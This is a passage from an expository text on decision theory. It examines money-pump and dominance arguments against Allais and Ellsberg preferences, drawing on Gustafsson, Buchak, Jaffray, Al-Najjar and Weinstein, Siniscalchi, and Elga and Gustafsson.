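A more cautious chooser would pay more to prevent the swap. With the same utilities, the limit is $1M × (1 − r(0.99) − r(0.10)). If r(p) = p³, this comes to $28,701, and she would still accept the swap if it came up. If r(p) = p, the limit is negative, because she maximises expected utility and values L2 at 1.09, so she welcomes the swap and would not pay to prevent it. An expected-utility maximiser with other utilities might prefer L1 to L2, but she would then also prefer the million to the gamble after the draw, so she could decline the swap and would not need to pay to prevent it.

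### The Independence Money Pump

This is an instance of what Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump, which works against anyone whose strict preference between two prospects reverses when each is mixed with a third. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise to the same lottery with A in place of B. She starts with the lottery between B and C. The exploiter offers to let her keep it for a fee, with no further offers. If she declines and the lottery gives her B, he offers to exchange it for A.

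In the Allais case, A is the 10/11 chance of $5M, B and C are both $1M, and p is 0.11. She starts with L1, and declining to pay leads to L2. The general argument assumes that if she prefers one prospect to another, she would still prefer it after paying some small amount. Here the amount can be anything below $9,900.

Like the upfront pump against cyclic preferences, this pump is BI-terminating, so the argument need not assume that she would trust herself after an irrational move. The argument does assume separability, meaning that the 89 tickets that can no longer win don't affect her decision about the swap.

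Gustafsson traces the pump to Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), a comment on an article by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Seidenfeld had asked which part of expected utility theory to give up, if any. According to the editors' note to the exchange, he argued for giving up the requirement that preferences form an ordering rather than independence, because violating independence leads to incoherence in sequential choice. McClennen replied that independence should go instead, and Hammond argued against weakening the theory at all.

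The pump supports only a weak form of independence, which forbids mixing from reversing a strict preference but allows the preference to become indifference. Someone who prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two mixed lotteries is therefore not vulnerable to this pump, although she violates the independence axiom as usually stated. In an earlier paper, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson acknowledges that the arguments for versions strong enough to yield expected utility theory need notably stronger assumptions.

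### Paying to be bound to the gamble

A person with Allais preferences can still prefer $1M to the gamble once the draw has narrowed to eleven tickets. She would decline the swap on her own, so nobody could charge her for withdrawing it. But the same pump works against her with L4 in place of L1.

Suppose that r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and u($5M) = 1.13, with the other utilities unchanged. She values L1 at 1 and L2 at about 0.992, and L4 at about 0.0622 and L3 at about 0.0611, so she has the Allais preferences. After the draw narrows, she values the gamble at about 0.98, which is less than the value of the sure million.

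If she holds L4 and knows that someone will then offer her $1M for the gamble, she predicts that she will accept and end up with L3, which she likes less than L4 before the draw. So she pays a small fee to have the offer withdrawn, although she could have kept L4 for free by refusing the offer. The chooser who would pay someone to bind her to an even chance of $3M is in the same position.

This second version never arises when r(p) is p² or any other power of p. A chooser with such a function prefers L4 to L3 exactly when she prefers the gamble to the million after the draw has narrowed, because 0.10 is 0.11 times 10/11, and under a power function the weight of a product is the product of the weights.

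Together, the two versions work against every sophisticated chooser who has Allais preferences and is not indifferent between the gamble and the million. For choosers who are indifferent, Gustafsson gives a different pump that adds a coin toss.

### Disappointment as an explanation

Some people who choose L1 and L4 may still satisfy independence. If getting nothing is worse for them when they could have had a sure million, then the $0 in L2 is a different outcome from the $0 in L4, and ordinary expected utility theory can fit both choices.

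The precommitment-fee pump does not work on such a person. Suppose r(p) = p and disappointment lowers the utility of the $0 in L2 from zero to −d. Her expected utility for L2 is then 1.09 − 0.01d, so she prefers L1 if d is greater than 9. If she would be equally disappointed to lose after accepting the swap, she values the gamble at (20 − d)/11, which is also less than 1 if d is greater than 9. So whenever she initially prefers L1 to L2, she later declines the swap, and she has no reason to pay anyone to withdraw it.

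Her willingness to pay to be bound can therefore help to show why she chooses L1 and L4. Someone who chooses them because of a risk function like p² pays because she expects that she would otherwise gamble away her million, while someone who chooses them because of disappointment keeps it without paying.

### How the two pumps compare

The comparison below uses the original numbers, with r(p) = p².

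| | Standard pump | Precommitment-fee pump |
|---|---|---|
| She starts with | L2 | L1 |
| Who loses money | Myopic and naive choosers | Sophisticated choosers |
| What the fees buy | A swap, then its reversal | The withdrawal of an offer |
| Limit on the fee | $9,900 for the first swap, possibly much more for the second | $9,900 |
| What she ends up with | L2 less the fees | L1 less the fee |

The precommitment-fee pump does not work on myopic or naive choosers. A myopic chooser who holds L1 sees no point in paying for what she already has. A naive chooser sees no need to pay to prevent the swap, because she plans to decline it. If the swap is offered, both accept it and end up with L2, having paid no fee. This is not the result they liked best before the draw, but L1 does not dominate L2, because L2 pays more on tickets 2 to 11.

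If the exploiter in the standard pump explains his whole scheme to a sophisticated chooser, she refuses to trade. In the precommitment-fee pump, however, he has to tell her about the swap, because otherwise she would have no reason to pay. The objection that the exploiter simply knew more than she did is fair against many standard pumps, but it doesn't apply here.

The limit of $9,900 appears in both pumps because in each case the chooser pays the fee expecting to get a sure million instead of L2, though only the sophisticated chooser actually keeps the million. In the standard pump, the second fee could be much larger, because the second swap takes the chooser from a prospect worth about 1 to one worth about 1.65. How much she would pay depends on her utilities for debts and for sums between $1M and $5M, which the example doesn't specify.

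The exploiter's position differs too. In the standard pump, he holds L2 after the first swap and owes her $1M. On tickets 12 to 100, L2 pays him the $1M he owes. On the other tickets, the second swap cancels the first. He therefore keeps the fees at no risk, provided he predicted her second choice correctly.

In the precommitment-fee pump, the exploiter collects the fee and does nothing further. But if the chooser refused to pay, someone would have to offer her a 10/11 chance of $5 million in exchange for $1 million. Whoever offered that swap would lose about $3.5 million on average, or about $390,000 after allowing for the 89% chance that it never comes up. She might doubt that anyone would offer it.

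Doubt about whether the swap will be offered reduces the fee less than proportionally. If she thinks the chance is even, not paying gives her a 0.5% chance of nothing and a 5% chance of $5M. She values this at 0.995² + 0.05², or about 0.9925, and would pay up to $7,475 to avoid it. Gustafsson's argument requires only that such a decision problem be possible and that the chooser know what it contains, so it does not need a plausible exploiter.

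The LessWrong post *Money pumping* distinguishes strong money pumps, which return the victim to exactly the same situation so that the exploiter can repeat them immediately, from weak ones, which yield money only once per set-up. The dean's trades with a cyclic chooser are a strong pump. Both Allais pumps are weak because they depend on a draw that has not yet happened, so once the ticket is known, the exploiter needs a new lottery to repeat them.

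### The 2026 exchange on LessWrong

Kendiukhov (2026) argued in *On The Independence Axiom*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in March 2026, that people can violate independence without becoming exploitable. His example of exploitation was a standard money pump, in which someone pays to change her plan before a coin toss and pays again to change it back afterwards. He held that a resolute chooser escapes by keeping to her plan, and that a sophisticated chooser is "also immune to money pumps" because she never adopts a plan that she will later abandon.

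The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated choosers who violate independence sometimes settle for dominated plans, and that this counts as a money pump on the usual definition, Gustafsson's.

Kendiukhov had already written that a sophisticated chooser's plan may be dominated, so the two disagreed mainly about what to call the result. Not every dominated plan involves a money pump, but the chooser who starts with L1 meets Gustafsson's definition because she pays $9,000 for a million she would have kept by refusing every offer.

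Kendiukhov accepted the objection and added a note to the post. He now claimed only that a sophisticated chooser is not exploited through a series of trades that she accepts one by one. That claim holds for the Allais pumps, but it would be false of cyclic preferences, because Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter gets a sophisticated chooser to make three trades in a row. Kendiukhov also concluded that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not, whereas in the original post he had treated both as ways to avoid exploitation.

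Another commenter proposed a pump that would take money from a sophisticated chooser indefinitely. It used Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 once they reach the city. Both know that she would not pay once she was safe, so he leaves her there.

In the proposed pump, she values her life at $1 million. The exploiter offers, for $999,999, to give her $100.01 in the city if she pays the driver. Paying would then leave her a cent better off, so the driver can rely on her to pay, and she accepts the deal. The exploiter next announces that he will also give her two cents if she does not pay. Not paying is now better by a cent, and she is stranded again. He charges another $999,999 to add two cents to the reward for paying, then adds two cents to the reward for not paying, and repeats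 this until she has no money left.

A third commenter replied that the scheme works only if she keeps assuming that the next two-cent offer is very unlikely, although it comes every time. An exploiter could take all the money of anyone who kept making this mistake. Even an expected-utility maximiser who shared her beliefs would keep betting that no further offer was coming, and would keep losing. The commenter who had proposed the pump withdrew it, conceding that she would pay only a very limited number of times, perhaps once.

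Even one payment of $999,999 is a lot to give up for a reason to hand over $100, and it is far above the Allais chooser's limit of $9,900. A chooser may pay up to the difference between how much she values what she will get if bound and what she predicts she will get otherwise. For the hitchhiker, that difference is almost the whole value of her life. But her case is not evidence about independence, since an expected utility maximiser may also prefer to keep her $100 once she is safe.

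The reply about mistaken expectations also applies to the Allais chooser. After taking her $9,000, the exploiter could break his word and announce the swap again. She would then pay a second fee of up to about $9,800, because she cannot recover the first and still prefers a sure sum to the lottery. But if she had expected him to do this, she would not have paid the first fee, because it would have gained her nothing.

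## Allais preferences after a coin toss: stochastic and statewise dominance

When a chooser with Allais preferences pays to have an offer withdrawn, she does so because of what she would choose once the draw had narrowed to eleven tickets. If she were indifferent at that point between $1M and the 10/11 chance of $5M, nobody could predict her choice, and she might have no reason to pay. Another argument against Allais preferences covers this case because it never narrows the draw. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa introduced it in 1961 and gave another version in his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*. The argument adds a coin toss to the four lotteries.

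### Two trades after the toss

The chooser holds lottery L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, but before anyone draws a ticket, an exploiter offers her a trade for a fee of $1,000. She can swap L3 for L4 if the coin landed heads, or L2 for L1 if it landed tails.

She accepts in both cases, because each trade gives her the lottery she prefers. With r(p) = p² and the earlier utilities, L4 is worth 0.0079 more than L3, and L1 is worth 0.0099 more than L2. If a debt of $1,000 has a utility of −0.001, and $1,000 off a $5M prize matters no more to her than $1,000 off a $1M prize, then the fee lowers the value of a lottery by at most 0.001, which is less than she gains from either trade.

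| Coin | Ticket | Probability | If she would refuse both trades | If she would accept both trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.5% | $1M | −$1,000 |
| Heads | 2–11 | 5% | $1M | $4,999,000 |
| Heads | 12–100 | 44.5% | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Tails | 1 | 0.5% | $0 | $999,000 |
| Tails | 2–11 | 5% | $5M | $999,000 |
| Tails | 12–100 | 44.5% | $1M | $999,000 |

Before fees, the two plans give her the same chance of every prize. Each gives her a 5% chance of $5M. If she refuses both trades, she wins it when the coin lands tails and the drawn ticket is numbered 2 to 11. If she accepts both, she wins it with the same tickets when the coin lands heads. The other rows add up to a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing under either plan.

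After the fees, she has a 5% chance of $4,999,000, a 50% chance of $999,000 and a 45% chance of owing $1,000. If she had refused both trades, she would have had the same chances of prizes each $1,000 larger, so the plan she carries out is stochastically dominated.

Accepting is not statewise dominated by refusing. If the coin lands heads and ticket 7 comes up, she gets $4,999,000 instead of the $1 million she would have got by refusing. She also does better by accepting if the coin lands tails and ticket 1 comes up. The states in which accepting pays more have a total probability of 5.5%. The exploiter loses money in those states, nearly $4 million in the first case, so he cannot collect his fees without risk.

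She has four plans for responding to the offers, and she can foresee which one she will carry out. This foresight does not help her here, because the tree contains no decision before the toss.

| Plan | Chance of $5M | Chance of $1M | Chance of nothing | Value after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.305 |
| Accept only after heads | 10% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 0.306 |
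| Accept only after tails | 0% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.308 |
| Accept both trades | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.304 |

The chances are for payoffs before fees. The plan she will carry out is her least preferred of the four. She most prefers the plan of accepting only after tails, which gives her the lowest chance of getting nothing.

### A smaller fee before the toss

In his book, Gustafsson adds an opening offer and calls the result the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump. Before the toss, the exploiter says he will make no offers after it if she pays him $500. She would then keep L3 or L2, whichever the coin gives her.

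A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the trades and predicts that she would accept whichever one came up, so declining the opening offer would leave her with the last column of the payoff table. Paying $500 gives her a 5% chance of $4,999,500, a 50% chance of $999,500 and a 45% chance of owing $500. The last column has the same chances with a larger fee, so she pays the $500.

She now has $500 less in all six rows than if she had refused every offer, so refusing statewise dominates the plan she carries out. The exploiter gets her money without bearing any risk.

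Myopic and naive choosers do not pay the opening fee, just as they would not pay to have the single swap withdrawn. Both then accept whichever trade comes up and pay $1,000, although the naive chooser had planned to accept only after tails. The sophisticated chooser pays only $500 because she has foresight, but of the three plans, only hers does worse in every state than refusing every offer.

On the same assumptions about her utilities, she would accept either trade at any fee below $7,900, so the exploiter can charge her nearly that much before the toss. This is a little less than the $9,900 she would pay to have the single later swap withdrawn, but the exploiter's offers are more believable here. The trade after heads costs him $390,000 on average before fees, about as much as the single swap would, because he exchanges a lottery with an expected payout of $500,000 for one worth $110,000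 on average. But the trade after tails earns him $390,000 on average, because he gives $1M for L2, which has an expected payout of $1.39M. Before the toss, the expected loss and gain cancel out, leaving him the fee. He could afford to make both offers if he can bear the risk, though he would want to back out once the coin had landed heads.

### Choosers who are indifferent between the million and the gamble

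The coin-toss pump uses only her preferences between L1 and L2 and between L4 and L3. All her choices come before the draw, so she never has to choose between $1M and the 10/11 chance of $5M on their own.

With the risk function r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and u($5M) = 121/105 (about 1.152), a 10/11 chance has weight 105/121. Once the draw has narrowed, the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M is therefore worth exactly 1, the same as the sure million. She still has Allais preferences, since she prefers L1 (worth 1) to L2 (about 0.993) and L4 (about 0.0634) to L3 (about 0.0611).

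The coin-toss pump works on her because she strictly prefers L4 to L3 and L1 to L2, and each preference is strong enough to outweigh the $1,000 fee.

Gustafsson uses the pump to defend a principle he calls Independence for Constant Outcomes. Under this principle, a strict preference between two lotteries must not reverse when only the outcome they share changes. L1 and L2 both pay $1M on tickets 12 to 100, while L3 and L4 both pay nothing on those tickets. Everyone with Allais preferences therefore violates the principle, whatever her preference between the million and the gamble taken alone.

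### What the pump assumes

She must prefer L1 to L2, and L4 to L3, strongly enough to pay something to swap. She must also respect separability, which here means ignoring what she would have held if the coin had landed the other way. She needs only modest foresight, because this pump is also BI-terminating.

The new premise is a dominance principle. It requires her to prefer one prospect to another if each possible outcome of the first can be paired with an equally likely but worse outcome of the second. In the payoff table, for tickets 1 to 11, each outcome on heads is paired with one on tails, and vice versa. For example, the $4,999,000 she would get if she accepts and the coin lands heads is paired with the $5M she would get if she refuses and it lands tails. For the other tickets, each outcome is paired with the one in its own row.

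Preferring L1 to L2, or L4 to L3, does not violate the principle, so Gustafsson is not assuming what he sets out to prove. The principle is also weaker than stochastic dominance, which Buchak accepts. Risk-weighted expected utility satisfies stochastic dominance because the risk function never gives a higher probability a smaller weight. Easwaran's extension of Buchak's rule, which allows people to care above all about the worst or the best possible outcome, also satisfies stochastic dominance.

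Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argued that preferences like these can lead someone to a plan that does worse than an available alternative in every state. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that choosing such a plan would be irrational, but denies that the better plan is available to a sophisticated chooser, because that chooser will not carry it out. If she is right, the person who paid $500 did not have the option of refusing every offer.

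### The sequential dominance argument

The pump assumes that the chooser predicts her later choices. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) had already used the coin toss without the opening fee. That argument requires neither predictions nor an exploiter.

Its central premise is the Principle of Prospect Guidance, according to which a rational agent does not follow a plan at any choice or chance node she faces or could reach if she prefers the prospect of another plan available to her at that node. The principle requires her to take L4 less the fee after heads and L1 less the fee after tails. If she would do both, she is following the plan to accept both trades. But before the toss she prefers the prospect of refusing both, because it has the same chances of better outcomes, so the principle forbids that plan. She therefore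 violates the principle at some node whatever she does.

Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences never force anyone, in any possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality. Allais preferences force such a violation here, so he concludes that they are irrational.

One might object that she has nothing to choose before the toss, because she is at a chance node. Gustafsson replies that a plan also covers later choices. In case that seems insufficient, he suggests adding an earlier choice between facing the toss and directly receiving the prospect of accepting both trades. She ends up with that prospect either way. The opening offer in the later pump resembles this extra choice, but the order of the outcomes differs. When she pays before the toss, she keeps what the coin gives her, so each prize is reduced in the same state in which she would have received it.

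This difference affects whether the case counts as a money pump. In the 2020 paper, Gustafsson wrote that the tree becomes a money pump if the lost money goes to an exploiter. In the book, he says that neither this tree nor Raiffa's two cases are money pumps, because the agent does not end up with a worse version, state by state, of what she would have had by walking away. He adds that Raiffa's 1961 version involved no violation of dominance.

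Suppose someone strictly prefers L1 to L2 before the draw, but strictly prefers the gamble to the million once the draw has narrowed the possibilities. The sequential dominance argument against her needs no dominance principle and no fee. Prospect Guidance forbids her to take the gamble, because she would be following a plan she likes less before the draw, and forbids her to keep the million, because she would be acting against her preference after it. But ruling out strict reversals, whether of this kind or the Allais kind, does not establish the full independence axiom.

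Gustafsson proves this with a deliberately implausible theory on which some outcomes are good, some are neutral, and others cancel good ones. The value of a prospect is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A certain good outcome is therefore better than a certain neutral one, but if each is mixed with an even chance of a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and it never strictly reverses a preference in either of the ways just described. But it violates the independence axiom by turning a strict preference into indifference.

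He also excludes the case in which someone prefers A to B but is indifferent between them when each is mixed with C. He makes every outcome of A slightly worse, by so little that she still prefers it to B. The mixture of the worsened A with C is worse than the original mixture, and therefore worse than the mixture of B with C. Her strict preference for the worsened A over B thus reverses when each is mixed with C. This step requires transitivity and a stronger dominance principle, under which a prospect becomes worse if some of its outcomes get worse while the rest stay the same. The full argument for the axiom also assumes completeness. The argument against Allais preferences needs none of these extra premises, so someone who rejects them still has to answer it.

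### Valuing the toss and the draw separately

The coin-toss arguments treat a toss followed by a draw as a single lottery over the final prizes. Decision theorists call this assumption the reduction of compound lotteries, and Etchart-Vincent stresses that it is often left implicit in arguments that violating independence leads to dynamic inconsistency. Someone who rejects the assumption can respect separability, have Allais preferences and still carry out the plan she likes best at the outset.

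Suppose that she values each lottery as it will look after the toss, then applies the same risk function, p², to the toss itself. If she would refuse both trades, heads leaves her with a lottery worth 0.0121 and tails with one worth 0.9901. The improvement from the first value to the second has an even chance, which gives it a weight of ¼, so the plan is worth

0.0121 + ¼(0.9901 − 0.0121) ≈ 0.257.

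If she would accept both trades, she gets about 0.019 after heads and 0.999 after tails, and the same calculation gives 0.264. Even before the toss, accepting both is now better than refusing both or paying $500 to prevent the trades, so the exploiter gets nothing from his opening offer. After the toss, she accepts the trade that comes up, as she planned.

Her plan is still stochastically dominated when judged by the probabilities of its final outcomes. But she does not accept that way of judging it, and the plan does better than refusing in some states, so refusing does not statewise dominate it.

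Her method also stops the pump in which she starts with L1 and faces a possible swap. She values the gamble after the draw has narrowed at about 1.65 and considers an 11% chance of getting it an improvement on her sure million, so she welcomes the swap instead of paying to have it withdrawn.

Etchart-Vincent considers this way out promising as a description of behaviour, since people often violate reduction, and credits Segal's work with showing that it avoids the usual normative difficulties. She suggests that theorists have neglected it partly because it makes it awkward to calculate with probabilities in decision trees. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposed moving the dispute between Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage from independence to transitivity and a reduction principle, under which only the probabilities of outcomes matter when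 choosing between uncertain acts.

Buchak cannot use this defence. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, applies the risk function only to the probabilities of final outcomes. On her theory, what a gamble contributes to a larger gamble depends on the rest of that larger gamble, so valuing the smaller gambles first and then combining those values gives the wrong answer.

The defence also has a problem of its own, even when no trades are on offer. Suppose the chooser holds L3 or L2 depending on the coin. She values this position at about 0.257 if she learns the toss first and the ticket later, but at 0.305 if she learns both together and treats them as one lottery. On the same assumptions about debts, she would pay up to about $48,000 to have the result of the toss kept from her until the draw, although this changes none of her prizes. Paying leaves her with less money in every state.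 She can defend the payment if she wants to avoid suspense for its own sake. But if she cares only about the prizes, she gets nothing for her money, and her reason for paying doesn't depend on any prediction about her own later choices.

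## Ellsberg preferences: a dominated bet and a fee to avoid information

The chooser who values the toss and the draw separately pays not to learn the result of the toss, no matter what she would do later. People with Ellsberg preferences also pay to avoid information, but they do so because they foresee how they would act on it. Their preferences concern ambiguity, which arises when a person does not know the chances she faces.

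### The urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible bets on its colour.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
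| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Daniel Ellsberg, who published the example in 1961, found that most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. The two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn, and the pairs differ only in the amount of that payment. The preferences therefore violate Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of the independence axiom for choices without given probabilities.

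The Choquet criterion, which the economist David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, allows both preferences. It has the same form as risk-weighted expected utility, but its weights attach directly to events, since the chooser may have no probabilities to transform. With the outcomes listed from worst to best, the value of a bet is

V = u(x₁) + Π(E₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + Π(Eₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Eᵢ is the event that she gets xᵢ or something better, and Π(Eᵢ) is the weight she gives it. The weight of "black or yellow" can be greater than the weights of black and yellow added together. If her utility is linear in money, a bet that pays $100 if E happens and nothing otherwise is worth $100 × Π(E), and a guaranteed extra dollar adds a dollar to its value.

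Suppose she is very cautious and weights each event by the lowest chance it could have. She then values the four bets at $33.33, $0, $33.33 and $66.67. For these bets, the Choquet criterion agrees with maxmin expected utility, in which a person values each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions.

### Jaffray's coin and urn

Jaffray's example, first published in 1998, adds a fair coin to the urn. His tree contains small bonuses, which are $1 and $2 here.

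At the first node, the chooser can take a bet called D. It pays $101 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Otherwise it pays $1. If she turns D down, she sees the coin land and then chooses a bet on the ball.

| After the toss | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $100 if red, otherwise $0 | $102 if black, otherwise $2 |
| Tails | $100 if red, otherwise $0 | $102 if yellow, otherwise $2 |

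After heads, she values the bet on red at $33.33 and the bet on black at only $2, so she would bet on red. She would also bet on red after tails, for the same reason. Turning D down is therefore equivalent to betting on red, which she values at $33.33.

D pays its large prize with a probability of exactly one-third. If the urn contains b black balls and 60 − b yellow ones, the probability is ½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90, and b cancels out. So D has no ambiguity. She values it at $34.33 and takes it.

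| Coin | Ball | Bet on red after either result | D | Bet on black after heads, yellow after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red | $100 | $1 | $2 |
| Heads | Black | $0 | $101 | $102 |
| Heads | Yellow | $0 | $1 | $2 |
| Tails | Red | $100 | $1 | $2 |
| Tails | Black | $0 | $1 | $2 |
| Tails | Yellow | $0 | $101 | $102 |

The plan in the last column pays a dollar more than D in every state. At the outset she values it most, at $35.33, but she rules it out because she would abandon it once the coin had landed. The toss removes the hedge between black and yellow and leaves her with a bet on a single colour whose chance she does not know, without giving her any information about the urn.

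The example also works for less cautious choosers, as long as they give black and yellow equal weights below one-third and the bonuses are small enough. Jaffray then proposes remedies, all of which require the chooser to give up separability.

The same tree can be a precommitment-fee pump. Suppose she already holds a ticket with the payoffs in the last column, and knows that after the toss someone will offer her a bet on red in exchange for it. She would accept, so before the toss she pays $1 to have the offer withdrawn, which leaves her with exactly the payoffs of D. She would pay any fee below $2. If the ticket guaranteed her more than $2, the fee could be larger, up to nearly $33.33, which is also the most she would pay to exchange a bet on black for one on red.

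Her exploiter's offer is also more believable than the swap offered to a chooser with Allais preferences, because that swap would lose the exploiter money on average. Here, the ticket pays $35.33 on average before the toss and the bet on red pays $33.33, whatever the mix of balls, so an exploiter who had to go through with the exchange would expect to gain $2.

### The claim that sophistication escapes dominated choices

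In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a critique of the literature on ambiguity, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008; revised version published 2009) seem to contradict Jaffray when they write that sophisticated choice "escapes the paradox of choosing dominated acts". Their evidence is a tree in which a naive chooser chooses a dominated act. The colours and prizes below are those of Jaffray's urn.

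The chooser can take the bet on red or yellow now, or pay $1 to wait. If she waits and the ball is yellow, she wins $100. If it is not yellow, she learns this and then chooses between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black.

A naive chooser pays the dollar because she plans to bet on black, which would give her the bet on black or yellow, worth $65.67 after the fee. But if she learns that the ball is not yellow, she values the bet on black at nothing, because there might be no black balls. She values the bet on red at $33.33, because the chance of red is now between one-third and one. So she bets on red, and her choices add up to the bet on red or yellow less $1, when she could have had that bet without the fee.

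A sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the bet on red or yellow at once. Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right about this tree. The better option leaves her no later choices, so she gets it just by choosing it. In Jaffray's tree, the worse option is the one that leaves no later choices, and the better plan requires later choices that she would not make. The two trees differ in the same way as the standard pump and the precommitment-fee pump against Allais preferences.

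In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi rejects most of their critique but agrees that naive choice, unlike sophisticated choice, can lead to strictly dominated choices. Jaffray's example shows that sophisticated choice can lead to them too, unless a plan counts as available only if the chooser would carry it out. On Elga and Gustafsson's narrower reading, Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not take their own examples to show that sophisticated choosers are open to money pumps.

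### Paying not to learn

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's next tree, a sophisticated chooser follows a dominated plan if someone charges her a fee to avoid information. Before she bets, she decides whether to learn if the ball is yellow. If she stays ignorant, she chooses between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. If she learns, she gets $100 when the ball is yellow, and otherwise chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black.

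Without the information, she takes the bet on black or yellow, which is worth $66.67 to her. With it, she would bet on red if the ball were not yellow, so her plan would amount to the bet on red or yellow, which is worth $33.33 to her. She therefore prefers not to learn whether the ball is yellow. Suppose staying ignorant costs $1.

| Plan | Red | Black | Yellow | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
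| Learn, then bet on black | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |
| Pay $1 not to learn, then bet on black or yellow | −$1 | $99 | $99 | $65.67 |
| Learn, then bet on red | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 |

She pays because she predicts that she would not carry out the first plan, although it would give her a dollar more in every state. She would pay any fee below $33.33. Jaffray says that such a person puts a negative price on information, and counts this as choosing a dominated plan, since someone who receives information can ignore it.

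Staying ignorant works as a precommitment device because her preference changes only when she learns something. Before the draw, a shortage of black balls does not worry her, since it would mean more yellow ones and the bet pays on both colours. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, the yellow balls can no longer make up for missing black ones. If she does not find out, her preference stays the same and she makes the bet she planned. The other bet remains open to her throughout, but she does not want it. She is like Ulysses' crew, who plugged their ears so that they would not hear the song, rather than Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not act on it.

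Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the chooser should be embarrassed, like a statistician who chooses not to look at some of the available data. They count a decision as rational if the person would not regret it after having the analysis explained to her. In their view, a smoker who flushes away her cigarettes passes this test because she cannot reason her craving away. They argue that an aversion to ambiguity, by contrast, is part of a model of the world that the chooser built and can change. They suspect the aversion comes from a habit that serves people well when an opponent can rig the odds, but that people misapply to urns.

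Siniscalchi replies that her choice does not show that she dislikes information. One option in the tree gives her information and the other lets her commit to a bet, and she gives up the information in order to commit. He compares her with someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2. That person need not like risk, since the gamble also pays more on average, and a risk-averse person whose utility is the square root of money would make the same choice. Testing whether the chooser dislikes information would require letting her commit to any plan she liked, including plans that depend on what she learns. Information could then only add to the plans available to her, so it could never hurt her.

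He also points out that in this tree the information would be useless to her even if she could commit herself, because the same two bets are open to her either way. In his modified tree, if she stays ignorant, her only options are a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on black. If she first learns whether the ball is yellow, she can take $100 when it is and choose between red and black when it is not. With commitment, the information would raise the value of her best plan from $33.33 to $66.67, because she could bet on "black or yellow". Without commitment, she would again bet on red after learning that the ball was not yellow, so her plan would be worth $33.33, the same as her best bet without the information. The loss from being unable to commit herself therefore cancels the gain from the information. In another of his examples, the information is still worth having even though she cannot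 commit herself.

Siniscalchi accepts the embarrassment test but thinks the chooser should first apply it to her own preferences. In his view, if she has reconsidered them and kept them, a theorist who objects to their dynamic inconsistency is only stating his own preference. Siniscalchi also sees no useful distinction between her preference for red and a craving for cigarettes, since both come from processes in the brain.

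His account explains well why she pays, but it doesn't change the payoffs in the table. She still loses a dollar in every state to secure a bet she could have had for nothing. Siniscalchi himself holds that rational preferences must not lead to strictly dominated choices. To defend her by that standard, he would have to say, as Buchak does, that the plan to learn and still bet on black was not available to her.

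### Elga and Gustafsson's general argument

The examples so far depend on a particular way of valuing bets, and the tree about yellow also depends on how the chooser revises her weights when she learns something. Elga and Gustafsson show that nearly any aversion to ambiguity leads to a similar loss.

Take one claim for which the evidence is clear, such as that a fair coin has landed heads, and one for which it is ambiguous, such as that there is life on other planets. An ambiguity-averse person may have these two preferences among bets with the same prize:

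1. She prefers a bet on heads to a bet on life.
2. She prefers a bet on tails to a bet on no life.

Elga and Gustafsson assume that her preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so when she learns something. They also assume a principle they call Learning Elimination: once she has learned a proposition that she did not already treat as negligible, her preference between two bets depends only on what they pay in the states that are still possible. If somebody draws a number from 1 to 500 and she learns that it is 5 or 18, she can compare two tickets only by what they pay on those two numbers.

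Learning Elimination is a weaker requirement than it may look. It restricts the chooser's preferences only after she learns something, whereas the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg preferences violate, restricts them beforehand. Both Buchak's theory and Schmeidler's are compatible with Learning Elimination.

The two claims match if there is life and the coin landed heads, or if there is no life and it landed tails. Given a match, a bet on heads and a bet on life pay in the same states, so she is indifferent between them. The same goes for bets on tails and no life. Given a mismatch, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on no life does, and a bet on tails pays exactly when a bet on life does.

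She cannot treat either possibility as negligible. If she disregarded mismatches, she would be indifferent between tails and no life, contrary to her second preference. If she disregarded matches, she would be indifferent between heads and no life, and between life and tails. Her first preference would then require her to prefer no life to tails, which also contradicts the second.

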